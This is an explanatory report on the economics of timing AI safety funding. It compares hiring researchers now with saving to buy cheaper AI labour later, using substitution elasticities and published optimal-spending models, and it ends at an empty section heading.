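# When to spend money on AI safety research if AI can do the work of researchers

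## The choice between paying researchers now and buying AI labour later

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Capability research makes them more capable, whatever the effect on that risk. Until recently, people did nearly all of both, but AI systems have begun to take over parts of the work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, probably in large part because of AI help. Funders of safety research therefore now have to decide when to spend their money as well as which projects to fund. They can hire people today, or they can wait and buy AI labour, which is research done by AI systems, by paying for the computing power that runs those systems.

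As an illustration, suppose a funder has $10 million and a researcher costs $330,000 a year, all in. The money would pay for about 30 researcher-years now. The funder could instead invest it and spend the proceeds on AI labour in two years. Suppose also that the investment gains 20 percent, AI labour by then does a researcher-year's work for $33,000, and there is a one-in-four chance that the money comes too late to matter. The $12 million would then buy the equivalent of about 364 researcher-years, or 273 after allowing for the chance of being late.

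Write v₀ and v₂ for the research that a dollar buys now and in two years, G for the factor by which the investment grows, and p for the chance that the money arrives too late. Waiting is better when

(1 − p) × G × v₂ > v₀

With the numbers above, (1 − p) × G is 0.9, so waiting is better if a dollar buys at least about 11 percent more research later than it does now. In the example it buys ten times more, so waiting is clearly better. The weakest assumption is the value of v₂, which was taken directly from a price list.

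### What goes into the comparison

A tenfold fall in price is plausible for work that AI can already do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, or tenfold over two years, before any gain from better chips. The estimate comes from the prices of a small set of openly available models. When Tadepalli pools it with three estimates from model training, the two-year figure drops to about sixfold.

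A fixed score, though, only describes performance on a fixed set of tasks. Tadepalli separates the cost of tasks that AI can do from the share of research tasks that it can do. If a safety project includes a step that no model can do, cheap AI labour on the other steps will not finish the project.

AI also affects the value of a dollar spent today. Researchers hired now use AI tools, which raise the output of a researcher or research organisation by a factor called *uplift*. This makes 30 researcher-years worth more than they would be without the tools. But AI may be able to redo some of that work for very little money in 2028. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, advise people who work on existential risk to plan for a world with abundant cognition, in which some current work may become obsolete.

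The 364 researcher-years of AI work are worth 364 human years only if AI can replace people at every step. If people still have to choose the problems and judge the answers, the value of AI labour in two years depends on how many people can do that, and hiring researchers now is one way to have those people available.

A funder can look up what an investment has earned, but the benefit of saving depends on how much research the larger sum will buy. If the money doubles and the price of useful research also doubles, the funder has gained nothing. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes the older form of the trade-off, in which saving earns a return that pays for more research in total, while spending early insures against advanced AI arriving soon.

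The remaining risk of waiting to buy AI labour is that the money will be spent too late. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points to statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic predicting full automation of AI research by 2028. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, and it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. If a funder sets money aside for two years in December 2026, it would become available in December 2028, after both dates.

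Money saved to buy AI labour later could come too late, most obviously if a catastrophe happens first. By then, a company may also have settled how it trains the models that matter. Or the best AI labour may not be for sale. IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it offers to the public, and an outside funder can pay only for the public ones.

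### Two uses of computing power

Suppose a team suspects that a training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. Someone has to read the earlier work, design a test, write the code and interpret the results. If AI systems do this work, they use *inference compute*, the computing power that runs trained models. The test itself may require training a dozen models with the method and a dozen without it, which takes *experiment compute*, the computing power used to train and test models in research experiments.

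The same chips can often run either inference or experiments, which is one reason people lump the two together. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate them, counting three inputs to AI research: human researchers, inference compute and experiment compute. They cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went into experiments and 10 percent into final training runs. They also quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

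When models become more efficient, the funder with $10 million can buy more thinking with each dollar of inference compute, but not necessarily more experiments with each dollar of experiment compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) points out that if useful experiments must use models close in size to the largest ones, each experiment needs more computing power as those models grow. A safety project that is mostly reading and argument might become very cheap while one that has to train large models stays expensive.

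### Substitutes, complements and the two elasticities

An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one thing when another changes by one percent. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to describe how two inputs combine. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which a buyer uses them when their relative price changes by one percent.

If margarine becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to butter and a household raises its ratio of margarine to butter by about 20 percent, the elasticity is about 2. Goods with an elasticity above 1 are *substitutes*, and the one that gets cheaper takes a larger share of the household's spending. Coffee and paper filters are *complements*, which means their elasticity is below 1. If filters become 10 percent cheaper, the household uses hardly any more of them per spoonful of coffee, because extra filters can't replace coffee. The elasticity is close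 to zero, and filters take a smaller share of spending than before.

Research involves two such pairs, and each needs its own number.

- The *labour elasticity*, τ, says how easily AI labour replaces human researchers.
- The *experiment elasticity*, σ, says how easily thinking replaces experiment compute, whether people or AI systems do the thinking.

A common way to write this down is the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), which assumes that the elasticity is the same at every mix of inputs. With H for human labour, M for AI labour and E for experiment compute, one such function gives the amount of thinking, T, and another combines thinking with experiments into research effort, R:

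T = [a·H^ρ + (1 − a)·M^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/τ

R = [b·E^κ + (1 − b)·T^κ]^(1/κ), where κ = 1 − 1/σ

The weights a and b lie between 0 and 1. As τ becomes very large, ρ approaches 1 and the first line turns into a weighted sum: AI workers simply add to the human ones. When τ is below 1, a fixed number of people puts a ceiling on T, however much AI labour the funder buys. The second line works the same way, with experiment compute setting the ceiling when σ is below 1. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes a product of powers of the inputs, which economists call Cobb–Douglas.)

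If τ is high and σ is low, AI can replace the researchers, but a funder saving money for later should expect to spend much of it on chips for experiments. If τ is low and σ is high, people are the scarce input and experiment compute matters less.

Published estimates often concern only one of the two elasticities, and papers don't use the same letters for them. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the spending of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, assuming that AI did none of the research labour in those years. For the future, they assume AI can replace human researchers perfectly, so their model adds the number of AI copies to the number of people. Their estimate therefore provides no evidence about τ. Tadepalli uses σ for the elasticity between AI and human labour, which this report calls τ. That model leaves out experiment compute, as Tadepalli acknowledges, but its range for human–AI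 substitution draws partly on Whitfill and Wu's work on experiments, for lack of more direct evidence. Because "the elasticity of substitution" in a paper on AI research can refer to either pair of inputs, a reader needs to check which pair is meant before using an estimate.

### From research effort to knowledge

Effort is not yet knowledge. An *idea-production function* is an equation for how fast new knowledge arrives, given the research effort going in and the knowledge that people already have. Whitfill and Wu use a standard form, which for a stock of knowledge S reads

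rate of new knowledge = θ · R^λ · S^φ

Here θ is a scale factor. The *parallel-work exponent*, λ, determines how much research speeds up when more effort goes in at the same time. If λ is one half, four times the effort only doubles the speed, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ determines how existing knowledge affects the speed. Old results can help produce new ones, but people also tend to find the easy things first. Tadepalli's example from capability research is removing duplicated text from training data, which can only be discovered once.

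Economists built these equations for technology in general. For AI, they usually apply them to the efficiency of algorithms, which has a unit, whereas safety knowledge has no agreed one. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures safety knowledge by the protection it gives, so that a certain amount of new knowledge halves the monthly chance of catastrophe. Gan adds that nobody has measured how productive safety research is in those terms, so the value of θ in particular is a judgement.

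The *takeoff period* is when AI does much of AI research and capabilities rise unusually fast. It matters here because AI labour may be most useful just when there is least time left to use it. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from AI Futures Project in August 2026, defines the period as starting when AI fully automates software engineering and ending when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its worked example, the period lasts a year and a half.

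Some authors call this period an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve that phrase for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any outside increase in human labour or computing power. A takeoff period need not involve either. In a research note on the paper, METR staff list ways an acceleration could stall, such as shortages of data and experiment compute, but say they cannot rule out a long and rapid one.

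### Who is deciding

The discussion so far has assumed that a donor is making the choice. A donor can save money and spend it on almost any date, but most donors can't influence the market price of researchers or AI labour, or when the takeoff period happens. When donors should spend is disputed. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue for holding most philanthropic money until the takeoff period, while Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues for spending far more of it now.

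An AI company has a different problem, because its main research budget is computing power, and it can't save unused chip time for later. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes the company as dividing one pool of computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, starting from an illustrative split of 50, 5 and 45 percent. Any increase for safety has to come from one of the other two uses. If the company takes it from capability research, it also slows down the takeoff period, which few donors could do.

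Timing also looks different inside a company whose computing power is growing. In Gan's scenario, the pool doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share provides eight times as much computing power at the end of an 18-month takeoff period as at the start. *Front-loading* means spending more of the safety budget early in the period than late. A company could also promise a total and leave the timing open, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had obtained by then to work on aligning superintelligence over the next four years.

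Regulators who limit how companies divide their computing power must do so without knowing how productive safety research will be. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. An inspector would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much work is a mixture of both. The proposal would therefore make companies publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used that share to improve its models would then be sharing the improvement with its competitors. The group would start the safety minimum low, at perhaps 5 percent, and raise it once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress.

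## Timing models in which money always buys the same research

Donors asked when to spend their money long before AI could do research, and they built models to work it out. In the published results, a dollar never buys more research once AI can do the work, so the results show what a funder should do if AI labour never becomes cheap.

### Discount rates and the case for waiting

In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how fast someone should spend savings that earn interest. Michael Dickens applies the result to donors in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (2020). The donor's capital earns interest at rate r. The *discount rate*, δ, is how much less good done next year counts than good done today. It covers practical dangers: human extinction, a government seizing the fund, later trustees losing interest in the donor's aims, or the best opportunities becoming less cost-effective.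 It does not include a preference for present people over future ones, because Dickens does not value future people less. η measures how quickly the benefit of extra spending declines. When η is 1, every doubling of spending adds the same benefit.

The donor does best to spend this fraction of the remaining capital each year:

spending rate = r − (r − δ)/η

When η = 1, the interest rate cancels out and the donor spends a fraction δ of the fund each year. Someone who puts the yearly danger at 0.5 percent should spend 0.5 percent of the fund a year. If the fund earns 5 percent, it will keep growing.

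A low discount rate therefore favours waiting. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, took this furthest in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), which concludes that patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. Compound interest is much of the reason. 80,000 Hours (2020), a careers organisation that interviewed Trammell, calculates that $1,000 earning 5 percent a year would grow to $17 million in 200 years.

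Patient funders have more reason to wait when other funders are impatient. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), Trammell studies funders who support the same cause but have different discount rates. In the simplest cases, the impatient funders pay for everything early on and the patient ones pay for everything later. In reply to a reader, Trammell guessed that a perfectly patient donor who shares a narrow cause with one equally rich, typically impatient donor should wait about fifty years before starting to spend.

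In 80,000 Hours' summary of Trammell's view, patient donors should stop waiting once they are rich enough to deal with a crisis better, or when they face one with unusually long-lasting effects. An AI catastrophe would have such effects, so a donor could accept Trammell's whole argument and still spend on AI safety now. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a recent restatement of that argument, makes no firm claim about existential risk, because there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing it changes over time.

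A movement has to allocate people as well as money. Sempere and Trammell model both together in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, with labour going either to direct work or to building the movement. Sempere's early draft on the same problem, *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (2020), plots the results over 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years. Labour is harder to save than money. Dickens has pointed out that the only way to store it is to turn it into capital and later back into labour, which may fail if the right people are not for hire. AI labour would make it much easier to turn capital back into labour.

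### When the arrival date is uncertain

For AI safety, δ depends heavily on when *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. AGI could make saved money useless by causing extinction, or by solving so many problems that there is nothing left to buy. Dickens turns forecasts of its arrival into yearly rates. If there is an even chance of AGI within n years, and the chance is the same each year, then

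yearly chance = 1 − 0.5^(1/n)

In 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus put the median date for AGI at 2043, 23 years away, which implies about a 3 percent chance of arrival each year. If the median were five years away, the yearly chance would be 13 percent. At η = 1, this change would raise the donor's spending rate by the same ten percentage points. That increase is an upper limit, since money might keep some of its value after AGI arrives.

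Dickens later built a model specifically for AI safety, in which a funder decides once a decade how much capital to spend on safety research and invests the rest. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. If the funder has paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and the funder gets some benefit from the leftover money. Otherwise everyone dies. If the median arrival date is around 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3 percent of capital a year in the few decades around that date. If the median is ten years away, the best plan is to spend 5 percent a year in the first decade and 1 to 2 percent a year after that if AGI hasn't arrived. If the median is a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for fifty years.

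These rates are low partly because leftover money has value in the model. In an earlier version, leftover money had no value, and the funder spent a much larger share each decade, under some conditions all of it. Dickens calls the model a toy and trusts only the direction of its result, that shorter timelines call for faster spending.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

The most detailed of these models is in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, October 2022). It assumes that a single funder controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well.

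Spending builds up two stocks. *Research*, S, includes technical knowledge, skilled people and safe models. *Influence*, I, is the degree of control that the funder's side has over how companies develop AGI. Whatever the funder doesn't spend stays in the capital, K, and earns interest. With x_S and x_I for yearly spending on research and influence, and the article's best guesses filled in, the stocks change like this:

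change in K = r·K − x_S − x_I

change in S = x_S^0.3 − 0.03·S

change in I = c·x_I^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25·I

The second line is an idea-production function like the one in the first section, with money in place of effort. The parallel-work exponent is 0.3, so doubling the research budget produces only 23 percent more research that year. The exponent on existing knowledge is zero, because Cook and Corlouer could not tell whether old research makes new research cheaper or more expensive. Research loses 3 percent of its value a year as it goes out of date. Influence loses half its value in under three years, since the companies the funder has built relationships with may fall behind others. Influence also gets more expensive as more people compete for it, which c represents. A dollar bought 60 percent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and eventually buys 2 percent as much.

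The funder starts with $4 billion and an interest rate of 20 percent, which falls towards 8.5 percent, the long-run return on American shares. The starting rate is high because it reflects the growth of the whole effective altruism movement, including new donors, over the previous seven years.

A CES function combines research and influence into a single measure of preparedness. Its elasticity is about 1.4, so a funder can partly make up for a lack of one with more of the other. (τ and σ relate to a different pair of inputs.) As preparedness grows, the chance of success, Q, follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off near certainty. In the medium case, Q starts at 10 percent, which is the chance that AGI would have gone well had it arrived in 2022.

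Users supply two points on the curve of arrival dates, such as a median of 2040 and a 75 percent chance by 2060, and the program fits a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates. With f(t) for the chance density of arrival at time t, the funder maximises

U = ∫ f(t) · Q(t) · e^(−δt) dt

For each possible date, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance that it goes well given the preparations made so far. The discount rate of 2 percent a year accounts for the risk of other disasters that would make the work pointless.

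Cook and Corlouer use optimal control theory to look for the best schedule. The method assigns each stock a shadow price, which is the amount one more unit of it at that moment would add to U. On the best schedule, the last dollar adds the same amount to U whether it goes into research, influence or savings, because otherwise the funder could do better by moving money to where it adds more. The shadow price of money must fall at the interest rate, because savings earn interest, and the funder must have spent all the capital by the final date. A numerical solver then searches for a schedule that meets all these conditions, but the one it returns may not be the best.

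If research output is proportional to the budget raised to the power of 0.3, doubling the budget cuts what the last dollar buys by 38 percent. Because returns diminish this quickly, even a funder in a hurry gains by spreading the money over several years.

### What the funder should have spent

The table shows the average share of capital that the funder spends each year from 2022 to 2030 under the best schedule. The figures in brackets show the improvement in U over spending a constant 4 percent a year, split equally between research and influence. The spending rates are approximate, and the article's figures for the hard cases vary slightly between passages.

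| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+37.6%) | 18% (+18.4%) | 15% (+11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39.3%) | 12% (+14.9%) | 10% (+12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12.3%) | 8% (+5.9%) | 5% (+1.6%) |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year and in some cases up to 35 percent. They put the actual rate at no more than 3 percent. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder, had spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, out of roughly $3 billion they assumed it had reserved for the purpose. They similarly estimated a rate of 1.9 percent for the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

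The best schedule was usually 5 to 15 percent better than spending only the interest, and 15 to 50 percent better than a projection of what the community was doing. These are relative gains, so a 15 percent improvement would turn a 30 percent chance of success into 34.5 percent. The 15 to 50 percent range is hard to reconcile with the table, where five of the nine gains over 4 percent spending are below 12.5 percent, although the table's figures are lower bounds. Another version of the article gives 5 to 35 percent.

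A harder problem calls for faster spending when AGI is near and slower spending when it is far away, because of the S-shaped curve. A funder facing a hard problem starts on the flat part, where a little more preparedness hardly helps. With decades to go, the funder does better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part, but eight years is too short for that. The S-shaped curve is also why more starting capital speeds up spending.

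The highest spending rates are the most doubtful. Spending 35% of $4 billion in a year would come to $1.4 billion, more than seventeen times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI risk in 2021. In the model, there is always another project to fund that is only slightly worse than the last. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that real funders were short of good large projects and of people to vet them. One reader suspected that spending so much so fast would do harm, for instance by making the movement look wasteful.

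The inputs are also rough. Cook estimated around 40 of them and reports giving each at least five minutes' thought, "sometimes no more". In November 2022 Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all of them at random from plausible ranges. The best constant spending rate in the simulation was 4 to 6 percent a year. When the rate could change in 2030, the best rates were about 8 percent before and 6 percent after. The simulation used few samples, but it is a better guide than the top of the 5-to-35 percent range for a funder who doesn't know which column of the table applies. It still supports spending faster than 3 percent a year.

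### A peak after the most likely date

In the article's second model, the funder has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, trust and money. The funder can convert this stock into direct work that soon loses its value, such as applying safety ideas to current systems. The best plan converts 5 to 10 percent of the stock a year if the median arrival date is 2030, and up to about 3 percent if the median is later. In every case, the heaviest spending starts after the most likely arrival date.

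A reader asked whether a result this odd counted against the model. The article had already offered a reason for the result, which is that waiting is better as long as the movement grows faster than the chance of AGI arriving falls. Suppose the movement's stock of effort grows by 20 percent a year and AGI is 5 percent less likely to arrive next year than this year. If the funder holds back a unit of effort, they have 20 percent more to spend next year, but the chance that AGI arrives that year and the effort is needed is 5 percent smaller.

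The shape of the distribution makes the result less strange than it sounds. A log-normal curve that starts in 2022, with a median of 2040 and a 75 percent point of 2060, peaks around 2027. A funder could start the heaviest spending several years after that and still be well ahead of the median. The growth rate is harder to defend. In the second model, the stock grows by 40 percent a year at first and 20 percent in the long run. If it grew at 5 percent, the funder would have much less reason to delay spending.

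### Inputs that events have overtaken

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, a few weeks after the article came out. Its founder's fortune made up $17 billion of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted for the whole movement. Without that fortune, the calculation behind their 20 percent interest rate gives about 7 percent. They had tried growth rates of 5 and 10 percent, and the best schedule became slower but stayed above what funders were actually spending. (A funder who holds shares in AI companies may expect to earn much more.)

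Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved further. In October 2022, the Metaculus forecast had a median of 2040, with a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2030. The earliest median in the table, in the left-hand column, was 2030, which gave the funder eight years. OpenAI now hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, less than a year and a half away. Such a system might fall short of AGI, and the company might miss its date. But a funder who takes the goal seriously has less time than in any case in Cook and Corlouer's table. In their main model, money left over when AGI arrives is worth nothing, so a funder with two or three years to go should spend most of its money, whatever the interest rate.

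Updating only these inputs would therefore make the case for spending now much stronger than it was in 2022.

### The research that a dollar buys

That conclusion holds only if a dollar buys the same research in 2028 as in 2022. Ramsey's formula has no term for the price of research. In Dickens's AI model, the funder can turn money into research instantly and at any scale, and a breakthrough in AI doesn't change how much research a dollar buys. Trammell's 2020 analysis allows costs to change over time, so it could include research getting cheaper, but its case for waiting is based on patience and compound interest.

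Cook and Corlouer listed AI assistants among the things their model leaves out, but expected the omission to have little effect. For users who disagreed, they suggested an optional feature called a *fire alarm*, a final period in which the funder knows that AGI is close and can still spend some money. Users could set the returns to research in that period as high as AI tools might make them.

They guessed the opposite, and lowered the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05 during the alarm, so that doubling the budget would speed up research by only 3.5 percent. They expected that only a few highly skilled people, perhaps inside the leading company, would have the access needed to do useful work. The main results leave out the alarm. When they included it and let the funder spend 10 percent of the money over six months, U rose by 36 percent. Trammell pointed out that this part of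 the model contains an error, because the value of late spending relative to early spending depends on whether one counts in dollars or in millions of dollars. This makes the 36 percent unreliable but doesn't affect the main results.

The assumption makes a large difference in the first section's example. If a dollar buys the same research now and in two years, v₂ equals v₀ and the condition for waiting simplifies to (1 − p) × G > 1. The left side is 0.9, so the funder should spend now.

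If returns diminish, the funder should spend some of the money now and save the rest. For example, if research in each period grows with the 0.3 power of the effort that the money buys, the funder should save 42 percent of the $10 million. If AI labour lets a dollar buy ten times as much effort in two years as it does now, the share to save rises to 66 percent, with the same interest and risk of being late. The tenfold figure assumes that AI can do every step of the research.

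## How substitutability changes the value of a dollar now and later

If AI can do only some steps of the research and its price falls tenfold, a later dollar is worth less than ten times as much as a dollar today, and may be worth less than a dollar today. How much less depends mainly on the labour elasticity, τ.

Leave experiments aside for now, and give human researchers, H, and AI labour, M, equal weights in the first section's CES function:

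R = [½H^ρ + ½M^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (τ − 1)/τ

Most funders add money to a field that already exists. They need to know how much research one more unit of an input adds, which economists call its *marginal product*. Differentiating R with respect to M gives

∂R/∂M = ½ · M^(ρ−1) · [½H^ρ + ½M^ρ]^(1/ρ − 1)

The part with the bracket equals R^(1−ρ), and 1 − ρ equals 1/τ, so the marginal products of AI labour and of researchers are

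∂R/∂M = ½ · (R/M)^(1/τ)

∂R/∂H = ½ · (R/H)^(1/τ)

As AI labour becomes plentiful, M grows faster than R, so R/M falls. With perfect substitutes, the exponent 1/τ is zero, and another unit of AI labour always adds the same amount. At τ = ½ the exponent is 2, so when R/M halves, the marginal product of AI labour falls to a quarter of its previous value.

### A hundredfold fall in price

As this report's own illustration, suppose the field has 100 researchers today and an equal amount of AI labour, so H = M = 100 and R = 100. Later, the same money buys 100 times as much AI labour, so M = 10,000, while the number of researchers stays at 100. The price of AI labour would take four years to fall that far at the rate Tadepalli uses for a fixed test score, which is about 3.2-fold a year.

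At τ = ½, the formula gives R = 2/(1/100 + 1/10,000) ≈ 198. R/M falls from 1 to 0.0198, and squaring that gives the value of a unit of AI labour relative to today, 0.00039. A dollar buys 100 of these units, so it is worth about 0.04 times what it is worth today. The table gives the results for other elasticities, with the last two columns as multiples of today's value.

| Labour elasticity, τ | Research output later | A dollar of AI labour later | One more researcher later |
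|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 5,050 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 3,025 | 55 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| ½ | 198 | 0.04 | 3.9 |

In the bottom row, cheap AI labour still nearly doubles total research. But the field would get most of that gain if it spent only a tenth as much on AI labour, which would make M 1,000 and output 182. A donor who saves up to add to the 10,000 units buys almost no extra research.

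### Where the answer flips

Somewhere between τ = ½ and τ = 1, a later dollar of AI labour is worth exactly as much as one today. Write P for the factor by which the price falls and a for the weight on human researchers, which was ½ above. If spending on AI labour stays the same, the flip point is the value of τ below 1 that solves

a · P^((1−τ)/τ) + (1 − a) = P^(1−τ)

With a = ½ and P = 100, the solution is about 0.71. The first section's allowance for interest and for the risk of being late, a factor of 0.9, only moves it to 0.72. The weight matters more:

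| Weight on human researchers | Price falls 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The flip point rises as the price falls further. Each dollar buys more AI labour, but the field already has so much that the extra adds little. At τ = 0.7 with equal weights, a dollar spent on AI labour later is worth 1.3 times one spent today if the price falls tenfold, 0.91 times if it falls a hundredfold and 0.44 times if it falls a thousandfold.

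Other funders can create the same glut by saving their money to spend in the same period. If the price falls 100-fold and the field spends ten times as much on AI labour as it does today, the flip point rises from 0.71 to 0.90.

A funder can roughly estimate a from budgets. Cunningham and colleagues show that when an organisation buys its research as cheaply as it can, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1 percent. If H and M start equal, as they do here, that percentage is the input's weight. So if a field spends three quarters of its labour budget on people and a quarter on AI, a is 0.75, and a hundredfold price fall favours waiting only if τ is above 0.83.

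This works only if the field divides its money sensibly today. The formula can be badly misleading when the starting mix is lopsided, as a commenter on Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* points out. The commenter's example is a world with today's chips but only one slow researcher, Bob. Someone there who treated Bob and the chips as a balanced starting point could "prove" that billions of superintelligent colleagues would speed up progress only about fourfold, even though the real world already goes far faster than Bob. Likewise, if safety researchers use much less AI labour than they should, estimates of a based on their budgets will be too high, and the true flip point will be lower than the one in the table.

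### One more researcher

As the last column of the first table shows, another researcher is worth more later than today unless AI labour is a perfect substitute for researchers, in which case the value is unchanged. The value rises because AI labour becomes cheap, so each researcher has far more of it to direct. At τ = 1, another researcher is worth ten times as much later as today.

Suppose early training gives the field 110 researchers later instead of 100. If human and AI labour are perfect substitutes, the extra ten researchers add 0.1 percent to the field's later output. They add 4.9 percent if the elasticity of substitution, τ, is 1, and 9.9 percent if τ is ½. Paying to train people now can therefore be worthwhile even if AI labour becomes a hundred times cheaper.

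A funder who saves could later hire researchers instead of buying AI labour, but would have to compete with everyone else for them. In the example, AI labour becomes the better buy once a researcher's salary exceeds 100^(1/τ − 1) times today's level. At τ = ½, that is 100 times today's salary. At τ = 2, salaries would have to fall to a tenth of today's level for researchers to be as good a buy as AI.

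### Adding experiments

Most research also needs experiments. Write T for the thinking that people and AI produce together, which the formulas above called R, and combine it with experiment compute, E, as in the first section, again with equal weights. AI labour then adds to thinking, and thinking adds to research output, R, so the marginal product of AI labour is the product of the two effects:

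∂R/∂M = ½ · (R/T)^(1/σ) × ½ · (T/M)^(1/τ)

In the row of the first table where τ = 2 and a later dollar of AI labour is worth 55 times one today, thinking rises from 100 to 3,025. But if experiment compute stays at 100 and σ is ½, research output rises only to 194, and the later dollar is worth 0.23 times one today. A shortage of experiment compute can therefore make a dollar of AI labour worth more now than later, even when AI is a good substitute for people.

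But a low σ affects what a funder should buy with saved money more than whether to save, because the money doesn't have to go to AI labour. Doubling AI labour again would raise output from 194 to 197, while doubling experiment compute would raise it to 375. Even if experiments cost as much as they do today, a dollar spent on them later is worth about 3.7 times one spent today, because much more AI labour will be available to make use of them.

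Low values of σ and τ pose different problems for a donor. A donor can rent more chips within days, and the price per calculation has been falling, but researchers with good judgment take years to train. If a whole industry tries to buy chips at once, the price will rise, but one donor's order hardly affects it.

Researchers can get around a shortage of experiments in other ways. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a forecasting model in which further automation of coding matters less and less as experiment compute runs short. One of its creators, Eli Lifland, expects AI projects with vast amounts of labour to move towards research that needs less compute, a shift the model leaves out. Davidson similarly argues that there may be several routes to better AI, and that researchers will take whichever is least limited by compute. More efficient algorithms also let researchers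 run more experiments of a given size with the same compute.

Davidson's argument is about making AI more capable. Safety researchers may have less freedom to switch to smaller models, because they sometimes need to know how the largest ones behave. Whitfill and Wu get values of σ on opposite sides of 1 depending on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models.

### The additive and multiplicative views

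*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, an online essay from 2025, describes two views of early safety work. On the additive view, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research. People do some of it and AI does more, and all that matters is whether the total is enough. On the multiplicative view, people become managers of AI researchers and get more out of them the better they understand the problem.

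The additive view corresponds to values of τ well above 1, and output becomes the plain sum of H and M as τ grows without limit. Today's output of 100 is then only about 2 percent of the 5,050 the field could produce later. The multiplicative view corresponds to values around 1. At exactly 1, R is the square root of H × M, so doubling the number of researchers raises output by 41 percent however much AI labour there is. Below 1, the number of researchers also limits how much AI can add to output.

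The essay's guess is that research skill built today will be worth ten times as much in the final stretch before very powerful AI. At τ = 1, the illustration happens to give the same figure for a researcher, but it also gives ten for a dollar of AI labour, so the multiplicative view alone doesn't justify spending everything now. It is a reason both to train people and to save money for the AI labour they will direct. The case for saving to buy AI labour fails only when τ is below the flip point.

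Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes the situation in which the additive view would be right. If AI can do alignment research at least as well as top human experts, no step has to wait for a person, and people could get at least as far as they would have with human labour alone, but much faster.

However, many copies of a mediocre AI researcher may not be able to match one excellent researcher. Tadepalli objects to models that simply add up research labour, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. David Demitri Africa (2026) argues that as AI makes it cheap to carry out research plans, senior researchers with good judgment become much more valuable, so the field should stop funding people for their ability to implement ideas.

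One reader of the essay on the two views agrees that people will be a bottleneck, but expects the main limit to be that companies can't safely use their strongest models, rather than a shortage of people who know a given problem well. If so, better methods for supervising AI would help every research topic at once. This argument is still multiplicative, with supervision methods in place of expertise. Another reader reported in 2025 that language models were useful to them only on questions they could almost answer already, because otherwise they couldn't tell a right answer from several convincing wrong ones. They were unsure whether better models would make this problem smaller or larger.

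Written work might also make later AI work more productive. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete line of research can help future AI systems choose what to work on. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgment about which directions are promising.

Half-finished theory is a weaker multiplier than a trained person, though. It helps only if someone with access to enough AI labour chooses to take it up, and commenters disagreed about whether outside researchers will have that access. A misguided theory could also misdirect later work. One commenter guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. That would cancel the tenfold gain at τ = 1, although neither number comes from data.

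### Evidence on the labour elasticity
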